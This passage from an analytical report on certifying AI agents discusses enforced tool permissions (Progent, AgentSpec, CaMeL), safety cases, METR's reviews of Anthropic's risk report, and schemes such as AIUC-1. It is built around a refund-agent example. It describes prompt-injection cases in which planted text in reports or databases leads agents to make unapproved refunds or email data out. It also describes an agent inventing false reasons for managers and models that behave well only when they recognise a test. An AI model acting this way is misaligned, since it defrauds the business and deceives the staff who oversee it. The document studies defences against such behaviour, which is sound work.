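Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check of this kind between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the details of the call, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. Forbidding rules take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. The refund shop might write these four:

| Tool | The software allows the call if |
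|---|---|
| Look up an order | The email address is the one the customer wrote from |
| Issue a refund | The order is the one the lookup returned, and the amount is at most $200 |
| Ask staff for approval | Always |
| Send a reply | The recipient is the customer's address |

In the hijacked refund for the $340 coffee machine, the model mistakes a planted sentence in the repair report for a manager's approval. With these rules in place, the case would go like this:

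1. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and $340.
2. The software compares the call with the rules. No rule allows a refund of $340, so the call never reaches the payment system.
3. The software returns a message with the reason for the refusal, and the model can ask staff instead.
4. If Dana approves the refund in the staff system, the software adds a rule that allows this one amount on this one order. Otherwise the payment stays blocked.

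The result of step 2 does not depend on how the model interprets the report. This guarantees that no single refund call above $200 reaches the payment system without an approval in the staff system, whatever the model reads or writes. The guarantee holds for emails in German and for attacks nobody has invented yet, provided that every refund call goes through the check, the check works correctly, and only staff can approve. A certifier would verify this by examining the software instead of running thousands of test emails.

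But the guarantee covers only a single call, and the shop's rule limits the total refunded on an order. Two refunds of $170 on the same order would both pass. The refund tool has to keep a running total for each order and refuse any refund that would take it over the limit.

The shop can write fixed rules because its cases are all alike. A general assistant needs different permissions for every task, so in Progent a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons exactly about logical conditions, determines whether a change would allow any call that the old rules didn't. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, while wider permissions need approval. If *A*(*P*ᵢ) is the set of calls allowed after the *i*th change, then between approvals

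*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

The property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement guarantees that planted text can't silently widen an agent's permissions, but it doesn't guarantee that the initial rules were sensible.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on agents built on GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But in that test, the software automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Confinement guarantees nothing when every request is approved, so the low rate mostly reflects how well the language model drafted the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and requests instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of the changes needed that review.

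*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that adversarial text in a tool's results may lead the model that updates the rules to relax them. The solver detects the relaxation, but someone still has to reject it.

An independent comparison is encouraging for Progent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite attacks repeatedly, based only on which ones had worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks close to zero, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. A classifier that had blocked every fixed attack let 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones succeed.

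Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much better when the user tells the agent to do whatever the material asks, without naming an action. Such an instruction, for example "deal with this customer's email", gives a language model little to base narrow permissions on, which is another reason for the shop to write its own rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Unlike Progent, AgentSpec stops only what a rule describes. If the shop forgets a rule, a bad refund goes through, whereas in Progent a legitimate refund gets held up. Another available response asks the language model to examine its own plan. A rule that uses this response isn't an enforced limit, because the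 outcome again depends on the model.

In tests on an agent that controls a robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for these tests by hand from detailed descriptions of the hazards, so the perfect result applies to dangers they already knew about. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the same kind of agent caught only 70.96 percent of the risky cases.

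### Separating instructions from data

Permission rules limit the damage after planted text has misled the model. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps planted text away from the part of the agent that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model receives only trusted instructions and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

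In the refund example, a sentence planted in the damage form instructed the agent to send a customer's record to a fraudster. The planning model works from the shop's standing instructions and never receives the form. It writes a program that has the quarantined model extract the order number and the type of damage, looks up the order, refunds the price if the order qualifies, and sends the customer a confirmation. The quarantined model then reads the form, but even if it follows the planted sentence, it can only put odd text into the field for the type of damage. The program has no step that emails a record to an outside address, so the agent doesn't send one.

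*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the guarantee that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new branch.

An attacker can still influence the values that go into a permitted call. If the form contains another customer's order number, the plan may refund the wrong order unless a security rule rejects order numbers that come from attachments. An attacker can also push the agent into the wrong branch of the plan. If the plan is to refund when the report describes a fault and to ask for a photo otherwise, an attacker can get the refund by forging the report. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate graphical interfaces, calls this branch steering.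 Those agents need plans with many more branches, so an attacker has more branches to choose from.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. The refund agent's user is a customer who may be a fraudster, so the shop has to treat the customer's email as untrusted. The planning model then has to write its plan from the standing instructions alone, and an unusual request may not fit any branch of that plan.

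Agents generally complete fewer tasks when they have to plan before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL, which plans this way, lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any rules on data, and adding such rules would probably block more tasks.

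They also showed that the guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinator worked with two agents, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary, with the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data out. The shop's refund agent could pass planted text to its fraud-checking agent in the same way.

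Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without a defence, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The zero attack rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any defence. The argument that data can no longer reach a planning model as an instruction is a better reason for confidence.

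Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL in another direction by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of all the orders in which its steps could happen. A model checker, a program that searches such a map exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. One rule for the shop could be

**AG**(refund ⇒ ¬amount_tainted),

which means that on every path, at every point, a refund must not use an amount taken from untrusted text. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, the planning model receives it as feedback and can repair the plan.

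This is possible for CaMeL's plans because they are written in a restricted form of Python without open-ended loops, which cannot express the endless Goldbach search. Where a plan repeats a step, the checker allows for any number of repetitions, so it may reject some safe plans. In the terms of the admission theorem, it certifies what it can and rejects the rest. The checker can establish that a plan asks staff before paying, but some questions, such as whether they agreed, can be settled only while the system is running.

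### What the guarantees leave out

An enforced limit doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with permitted actions. The customer with twelve cracked kettles receives $768 without any call breaking the rule on amounts. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who gets an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. They also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes. For example, the refund agent could tell a customer that a kettle with an electrical fault is safe to use, and no rule on recipients would stop the reply because it goes to the right address. For these harms, the shop still depends on detectors and statistical evidence from testing.

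The policy can be wrong. If the shop writes "$200 per refund" when it means "$200 per order", the software will reliably enforce the wrong limit. A rule that sends confirmations to the address on file will send them there even when a former husband reads that inbox. The people who approve exceptions can also be wrong. If the agent invents a fire and Dana believes it, the staff system will contain a genuine approval and the $340 will go out.

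Finally, the software may not do what its author intended. An agent may have a tool that the check doesn't cover, as can happen with Progent when it runs as a separate service outside the agent. The check may read the amount of a refund but ignore the quantity field, so a refund for two items at $170 each counts as $170. If two refund calls arrive at the same moment, the check may read a running total of zero for each and let both through. A certifier can look for faults like these by sending calls designed to trigger them straight to the refund tool, without running the model.

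## What a certificate can cover and when it should lapse

If a certifier has confirmed that the refund tool enforces its $200 cap, the finding still holds after the vendor replaces the model, because the tool's code is the same. The 3,000 clean test runs of the old model don't carry over to the new one. A certificate that relies on both therefore has to state what it covers and which changes end it.

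### Four things a certifier could certify

Suppose the shop bought its agent from a vendor and later adds a tool of its own, which issues store credit. The certificate it already holds could cover any of four things:

| What the certifier examined | After the shop adds the tool | What the certificate is worth to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | Still valid | Little, since it never covered tools or policy |
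| The vendor's product with its four standard tools | Valid only for buyers who run it as shipped | A starting point for the shop's own tests |
| This shop's deployment | Lapses | The most, while it lasts, because it covers the shop's own refunds |
| The shop as an organisation | Valid if the shop followed its procedure for changes | Evidence that somebody tests changes, but not that the agent passes |

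Certificates that claim the least about this agent remain valid most easily. The deployment certificate should lapse because the agent can now get around the cap on refunds by issuing store credit. When the refund tool blocks a $340 payment, the agent can issue $340 in credit instead.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) rank what an agent can do on five levels, from reasoning about the text it receives to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that a new tool increases an agent's reach only if it expands what the agent can accomplish in its task. For example, a second lookup tool that returns the same orders as the first would not increase the agent's reach.

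A certifier also has to consider what content a tool brings into the agent. A tool that reads a courier's tracking page can't pay anybody, so it ranks well below the refund tool. But the page may include notes typed by strangers, which gives attackers a new place to plant instructions. The shop should rerun its injection tests before connecting the tool.

Certifying the organisation makes more sense for a company that constantly changes its models. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole AI company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The shop probably needs a certificate for its deployment and some assurance that nobody can add a tool without telling the certifier.

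### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case is the structured argument behind a certificate. It divides a top claim into sub-claims that would together make the top claim true, and states the evidence and remaining doubts for each sub-claim.

For the refund agent, the top claim might be that at most one in 1,000 requests for more than $200 leads to a refund that no manager approved, or that a manager approved because the agent gave a false reason. An invented safety case could support it like this:

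| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No order's refunds exceed $200 in total without a recorded approval | Enforced limit, checked by reading the code and sending 200 calls straight to the tool | Another tool may pay out money |
| Only staff can record an approval | Failed attempts to do so from the agent's account | A manager may share a password |
| The agent rarely gives managers a false reason | 300 test runs without one | The agent may have recognised the test |
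| A detector stops most false reasons before a manager reads them | A model judge stopped 45 of 50 staged ones | Staged lies may be easier to spot |
| The test emails resemble real ones | They come from last month's inbox | Returns after Christmas may differ |

The weakest link is the evidence about false reasons. The software guarantees that a manager approved the refund, but not that the manager knew the facts. After 300 clean runs, the agent could still be inventing a reason in 1 percent of large requests. The judge missed five staged cases out of 50, so its true miss rate could be as high as 20 percent. If managers believe every false reason that reaches them, the rate of bad refunds could be

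0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002,

or one in 500. This is twice what the top claim allows. (Multiplying two 95 percent limits doesn't give an exact 95 percent limit, but it is close enough to show the problem.) With 3,000 clean runs instead of 300, the figure would fall to one in 5,000. At 10 cents a run, that costs the shop another $270, which is a better use of money than checking the refund tool's code a second time.

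A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. People who write a safety case usually want approval, so someone else has to look for flaws in it.

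### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a safety case on a much larger scale. One section uses eight claims to argue that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. For example, it claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The section also lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

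According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on August 14. It covers the period to July 15 and rates the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, two of which it describes only as making such misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each made misalignment three times less likely, four together would make it about 80 times less likely. But these four may not be independent, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine more than one of them.

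In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

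METR accepted the conclusion but not most of the support for it, which affects how long the conclusion stays valid. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, the finding expires when a more capable model replaces it. The same problem applies to the test result for the refund agent, which resisted every attack because it couldn't open attachments.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the argument but couldn't independently check the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

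A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more internal data and covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is a poor trigger for ending a certificate if well-informed people can't tell whether a model has crossed it. An event that is easy to check, such as the shop adding a tool that can pay out money, is a much better trigger.

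Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of auditing such claims, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute "somewhat unlikely". The refund agent's figure of one in 1,000 is easier to refute, though it covers a far smaller danger.

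### What automated vehicles suggest

Engineers who build automated vehicles face a similar difficulty, because they can't test a car on every road. They therefore specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped streets in one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, without snow. If it starts to snow, the vehicle has to stop somewhere safe.

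UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case from the developer instead of prescribing a fixed list of road tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case still holds in use. If the case assumes that a car detects cyclists from 50 metres away, a series of late detections can show that the assumption is wrong before there is a collision.

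The refund shop can copy much of this. Its certificate covers emails in English about orders of up to $1,000. Before the model receives an email, ordinary software can check the order value, and a language detector can check the language with few errors. Emails outside those conditions go to staff, which is the agent's equivalent of pulling over. As an indicator, the shop could read 50 of the agent's requests to managers each week and count the reasons in them that the customer never gave.

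The weather analogy fails for the remaining condition, that customers aren't trying to manipulate the agent, because a fraudster tries to look like an honest customer. Neither the agent nor the shop can reliably tell which emails violate this condition, so the shop needs either a separate safety claim that covers attackers or limits on the agent that hold no matter who sends the email.

Evidence is also easier to pool for vehicles, because a thousand robotaxis with the same software and sensors produce one large driving record. Shops that use the same refund agent may have different tools, policies and customers, so a clean record in one shop is weaker evidence about how the agent will behave in another.

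### What medical software suggests

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software that learns from data can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates together with the product. To do so, it submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided it still finds an agreed share of strokes. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, but the maker would need one to teach the program to look for tumours.

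A plan for replacing the refund agent's model could require the following:

- The new version completes 3,000 fresh large-request runs without a violation.
- The judge stops at least 45 of 50 staged false reasons written by the new model.
- The agent needlessly refuses fewer than 2 percent of legitimate requests.
- For the first week, staff check every payment, and the shop keeps the old version ready.

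This protects less well here than it does for the stroke program, whose one narrow output can be tested fairly directly with labelled scans. A new language model can change the agent's behaviour in ways that none of these four conditions measure. For example, OpenAI's newer models attacked outsiders more often in AISI's simulations, and a test of refunds would not have detected this. The plan also assumes that the shop knows when the model changes, but the shop, unlike a device maker, doesn't control the updates. Its contract with the vendor should therefore fix the model version and require notice before any replacement.

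According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids a new assessment for every minor release, but it only works if the scope excludes changes that could invalidate the original assessment.

### Letting parts of a certificate lapse

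A safety case shows which evidence depends on which part of the system, so one change needn't cancel everything:

| Evidence | Vendor replaces the model | Shop adds store credit | Shop starts selling in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap in software | Stands | Stands, but doesn't cover credit | Stands if the code handles euros |
| Clean test runs | Lapse | Lapse | Don't cover emails in German |
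| Judge's catch rate | Lapses | Doesn't cover requests about credit | Doesn't cover requests in German |
| Weekly comparison of payments with approvals | Stands | Has to include credit | Stands if the records are complete |

Refunds in euros are easy to overlook. If the code enforcing a $200 limit checks only the number, a €200 refund passes even when it is worth more than $200.

The certifier and the shop can agree on such a table in advance. Some changes won't appear in any column, such as a product recall that brings in many unusual requests. For those, the certificate needs a trigger based on measurements, such as a doubling in the share of unusual cases.

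### A proposal to certify agents by simulation

The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal proposed in June 2026 is much stricter about changes. A cryptographic signature ties it to one version each of the agent's code, the model and the formal description of the business. Changing any of them voids the certificate. It also expires after a set time, and no other agent can use it.

The formal description, called an ontology, lists the roles in a business, the terms it uses and the rules it has to follow. Software uses the ontology to derive an "operational envelope", which states what the agent may do, which subjects it may deal with, which safety and regulatory rules apply, and how independently it may act. Other software then writes test scenarios. For each rule, it writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should detect a violation. For a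 numerical limit, it also writes scenarios just above and below the limit, so the $200 rule would lead to requests for $199 and $201.

A language model judges the agent's responses. An agent is approved if it passes at least 95 percent of its scenarios. If it passes at least 80 percent but less than 95, it can still go into use with a person's consent. Below 80 percent, the platform blocks it. Tuan and Sanyal describe these thresholds as illustrative and haven't calibrated them against real incidents.

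Their pilot mainly tested whether the method writes better test scenarios. They compared four ways of prompting a model to write them, for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam. They produced 1,800 scenarios and checked them against 125 legal requirements and 25 faults planted in the agents:

| What the scenario writer received | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults caught when run |
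|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented user types and kinds of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology clearly outperformed the invented user types on coverage, and the result held when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its advantage over the simplest prompt and plain text passages was too small to be statistically reliable, so the formal structure may add little beyond the information it contains. The four methods did not differ significantly in how many faults they caught.

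The proposal also requires scenarios to cover 95 percent of the applicable rules, but the best method covered about half of that. No agent in the pilot reached the 95 percent pass rate, so none would have received full approval. The software that would run the simulations and block uncertified agents is still a proposed design.

The method assumes that the ontology contains every rule that matters, that simulated cases resemble real ones, and that the judge is right. If nobody has entered a rule about reporting electric shocks, the software won't generate a scenario about a customer who got a shock from her kettle. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that the ontology may be incomplete. They also disclose that one person designed both the ontology and the list of legal requirements, and that Tuan founded the company that sells the platform.

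Voiding the certificate after any change to the software is simple to enforce, but it is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. Correcting a spelling mistake in the code would end the certificate, but a wave of fraud would not, because the software hasn't changed.

### Whether a certificate that needs constant renewal is worth having

Khan and colleagues use the term "static guardrail problem" for the practice of certifying a system as responsible once and assuming it will stay that way. They want governance to be continuous, with software that checks each action against current policy and detects when an agent drifts from its stated goal.

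A shop pays for a certificate because it wants to know, before installing the agent, how it will behave. One could therefore object that if the certifier has to keep checking, the certificate seems to show only that the agent was fine last week. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk from the most advanced AI even over a period of months, which strengthens the objection.

But continuing surveillance lets the certifier make a different promise in advance, that a fault will not last beyond a set time. Take the shop's original agent, whose $200 rule exists only in its instructions. Suppose the vendor replaces the model the day after certification, and the agent then pays 5 percent of large requests without approval. With 20 such requests a day, the shop makes one bad refund of about $340 daily. If nobody checks until the certificate expires on June 30, 2027, seven months later,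 the shop will have paid out about $72,000. If somebody compares payments with approvals every week and stops the agent at the first mismatch, the loss is at most about $2,400.

To promise this, the certifier only has to show that the weekly comparison works, not predict the new model's behaviour. It can test the comparison by adding a few false payments to the log and checking whether staff find them. Retesting is also far cheaper than for a car, since 3,000 runs cost $300, and it can start as soon as the vendor announces a change.

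But the reply works only for harm that somebody will notice and that the shop can tolerate until then. A leaked home address meets neither condition, so the objection is right for harm like this. The shop has to rely on an enforced limit on who receives the agent's emails, or give the agent no access to home addresses.

Surveillance also has to check that safeguards are running. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were not running on 133 million chats by contractors. Throughout those eleven months, the company could truthfully have told an inspector that it had such filters. The shop can test its own safeguard by sending its refund tool an unapproved $340 test refund every week and confirming that the tool refuses it.

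## Existing certification schemes and government rules

The shop can send test refunds through its own software every week, but it can't test an agent it hasn't bought yet. To compare vendors, it needs a certificate issued by somebody else. The scheme closest to certifying an agent is AIUC-1, which an American startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. Governments have mostly published voluntary guidance. The European Union has a binding law, but vendors assess themselves for most of the uses the law treats as high-risk.

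### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a list of requirements for companies that sell or run agents. The version of July 15, 2026 accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. It has 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | One that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
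| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test the risks on the vendor's own list |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop tool calls that take unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change to the system |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use for cyberattacks |

Each requirement comes with controls, which are measures a vendor can take to meet it. Some controls are mandatory and others are supplemental. A few requirements are optional, including the one for flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

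AIUC illustrates this with an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the limits on transactions, the records of tool calls, and the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The combination is sensible because the tests may reveal gaps in the limits. But human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so the shop can't tell from the certificate alone whether the agent gets a manager's approval before it pays out $340.

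Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, explains that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Combined with AIUC's own account, the process goes like this:

1. The vendor settles which agents the assessment will cover.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards.
3. AIUC works with the vendor to close them.
4. AIUC tests the agent for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks, invented facts and unsafe tool calls.
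5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.
6. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a web page by Fin, which makes customer-service agents. LRQA, an assessment firm, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early holders. BSI, the British standards company, also audits vendors' operational controls for the scheme.

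ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. Even if the agents had passed every test, and the tests were a random sample of the attacks they will face, the failure rate in any one category could still be about 0.7 percent. Buyers should ask how many tests an agent failed in each category, which is hard to infer from the total number of tests.

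### What the vendor decides

The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor could certify a version of the refund agent that only looks up orders and writes replies, then sell the shop one that also pays refunds. The certificate would be accurate but wouldn't cover the payment tool, which the shop is most worried about.

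AIUC has proposed a definition of an agent to the Financial Stability Board, and recommends that an assessment list the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and points of human approval. If every AIUC-1 certificate included such a list, a buyer could quickly see that the refund tool was missing. Until then, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

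The vendor also writes its own list of risks. If the list includes unapproved refunds, outside testers have to try to cause them every three months. If it doesn't, the testers might still cover unapproved refunds in their general tests of tool calls, but the shop can't count on it. In the society domain, a vendor can meet the requirements by either implementing safeguards or documenting them, so Zeltser recommends checking what testing was behind them.

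Finally, the vendor picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser thinks promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. AIUC-1 is partly protected because AIUC runs the technical tests, so a lenient auditor can't make the attacks easier. But an auditor might still accept a document describing a filter without checking that the filter is switched on.

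Even a careful audit of the vendor's product reveals little about how the shop sets it up. AIUC acknowledges that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled in the buyer's environment. If the shop raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, it has to test the result.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser considers this the most serious structural problem and compares it to credit ratings, where companies pay for their own ratings. That arrangement helped push ratings too high before the 2008 crash.

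AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before the tests, which deserves as much attention. For management systems, the international rules bar a certifier from also working as a consultant, because it would be judging its own advice. Those rules don't bind AIUC, because it certifies agents. But a tester who has just helped a vendor block certain attacks knows which attacks the agent can now handle. If the test consists mainly of those attacks, the agent will do well for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well against the old attacks in AgentDojo.

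The founders reply that their insurance business gives AIUC the opposite incentive, since it would directly bear losses on certified agents. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), chief executive Rune Kvist says that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He compares the scheme to crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than carmakers. This is a good reply if AIUC really does bear the losses, unlike rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate investors each time a highly rated bond defaulted.

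How much AIUC would lose from an insurance claim depends on its contracts. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC earns a commission and a contingent commission on a partner insurer's policies. A contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor pays a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $15,000 regardless of claims and another $5,000 if claims stay low. A $1 million claim would then cost AIUC $5,000, and the insurer would pay the claim. AIUC would also suffer if the insurer dropped it as a partner, so its incentive to test strictly is probably stronger than a $5,000 loss alone would create, but it is still much weaker than if AIUC paid the claim itself.

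In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, launched an assurance service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's involvement could ease doubts about who supervises the auditors, but it doesn't by itself separate the company that wrote AIUC-1 from the company that runs the tests.

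### What insurance adds

Insurance compensates people after something has gone wrong. Goldman's examples are a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. In principle, a buyer could also learn about an agent's risk beforehand from the price of a policy. Each year the shop gets about 7,300 requests over $200. If its agent pays one in 1,000 of them without approval, at $340 each, the shop loses about $2,500 a year. If it pays 5 percent of them, the loss is about $124,000. An insurer who could tell these two agents apart would charge very different premiums for them.

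Insurers need evidence to tell safer agents from riskier ones. Car insurers have decades of claims data, but agents are new and their models change every few months. ElevenLabs says the certification tests provide the risk profiles that insurers need. If so, the premium mostly reflects the test results, and a buyer who already has the certificate learns little more from it. Premiums will depend less on the tests as claims accumulate, at least for agents that don't change much.

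Even an insurer that bears every loss cares only about losses that lead to claims. If the refund agent sends a woman's new address to her former husband, she may never learn how he found her, and nobody will file a claim. Policies also have limits and exclusions. In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026) suggests that company directors ask their AI vendors who underwrites them and what the policy excludes, which seems to me the most useful question in this area.

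Insurers could still become powerful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at almost any major oil terminal. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their insurance, Iran's exports plummeted. If large companies refused to buy uninsured agents, insurers would in effect decide which agents could be sold, and vendors would build their agents to pass the tests insurers preferred.

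That would make any gap in those tests much more costly. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If a thousand shops used agents built on the same model and certified with the same tests, a fraudster who found an attack that the tests missed could rob all of them in the same week, and the insurer would receive their claims together.

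### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. An auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

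This scheme separates the roles that AIUC combines. ISO and IEC write the standard, and independent certification bodies issue the certificates. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those bodies must be able to do, as EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains. The organisation seeking certification still chooses and pays its certifier, so the certifier still has an incentive to be lenient, but a higher body can withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

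The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, runs a certification scheme called STAR for AI. Certifiers must meet the alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), and they assess organisations against its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of measures for AI systems. The alliance's public registry also lists holders of AIUC-1, so a buyer who finds a vendor there has to check which certificate it holds.

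None of the three schemes fills all six blanks of a complete safety claim:

| Blank | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | The agent the vendor puts forward | The organisation's management system | The organisation's controls for the services covered |
| Operating conditions | The deployment the vendor describes | None for a particular agent | None for a particular agent |
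| Behaviour ruled out | Broad kinds, such as unauthorised tool calls | None | None |
| Maximum rate | None | None | None |
| Statistical confidence | None | None | None |
| Until when | One year, with tests every three months | Three years | The expiry date on the certificate |

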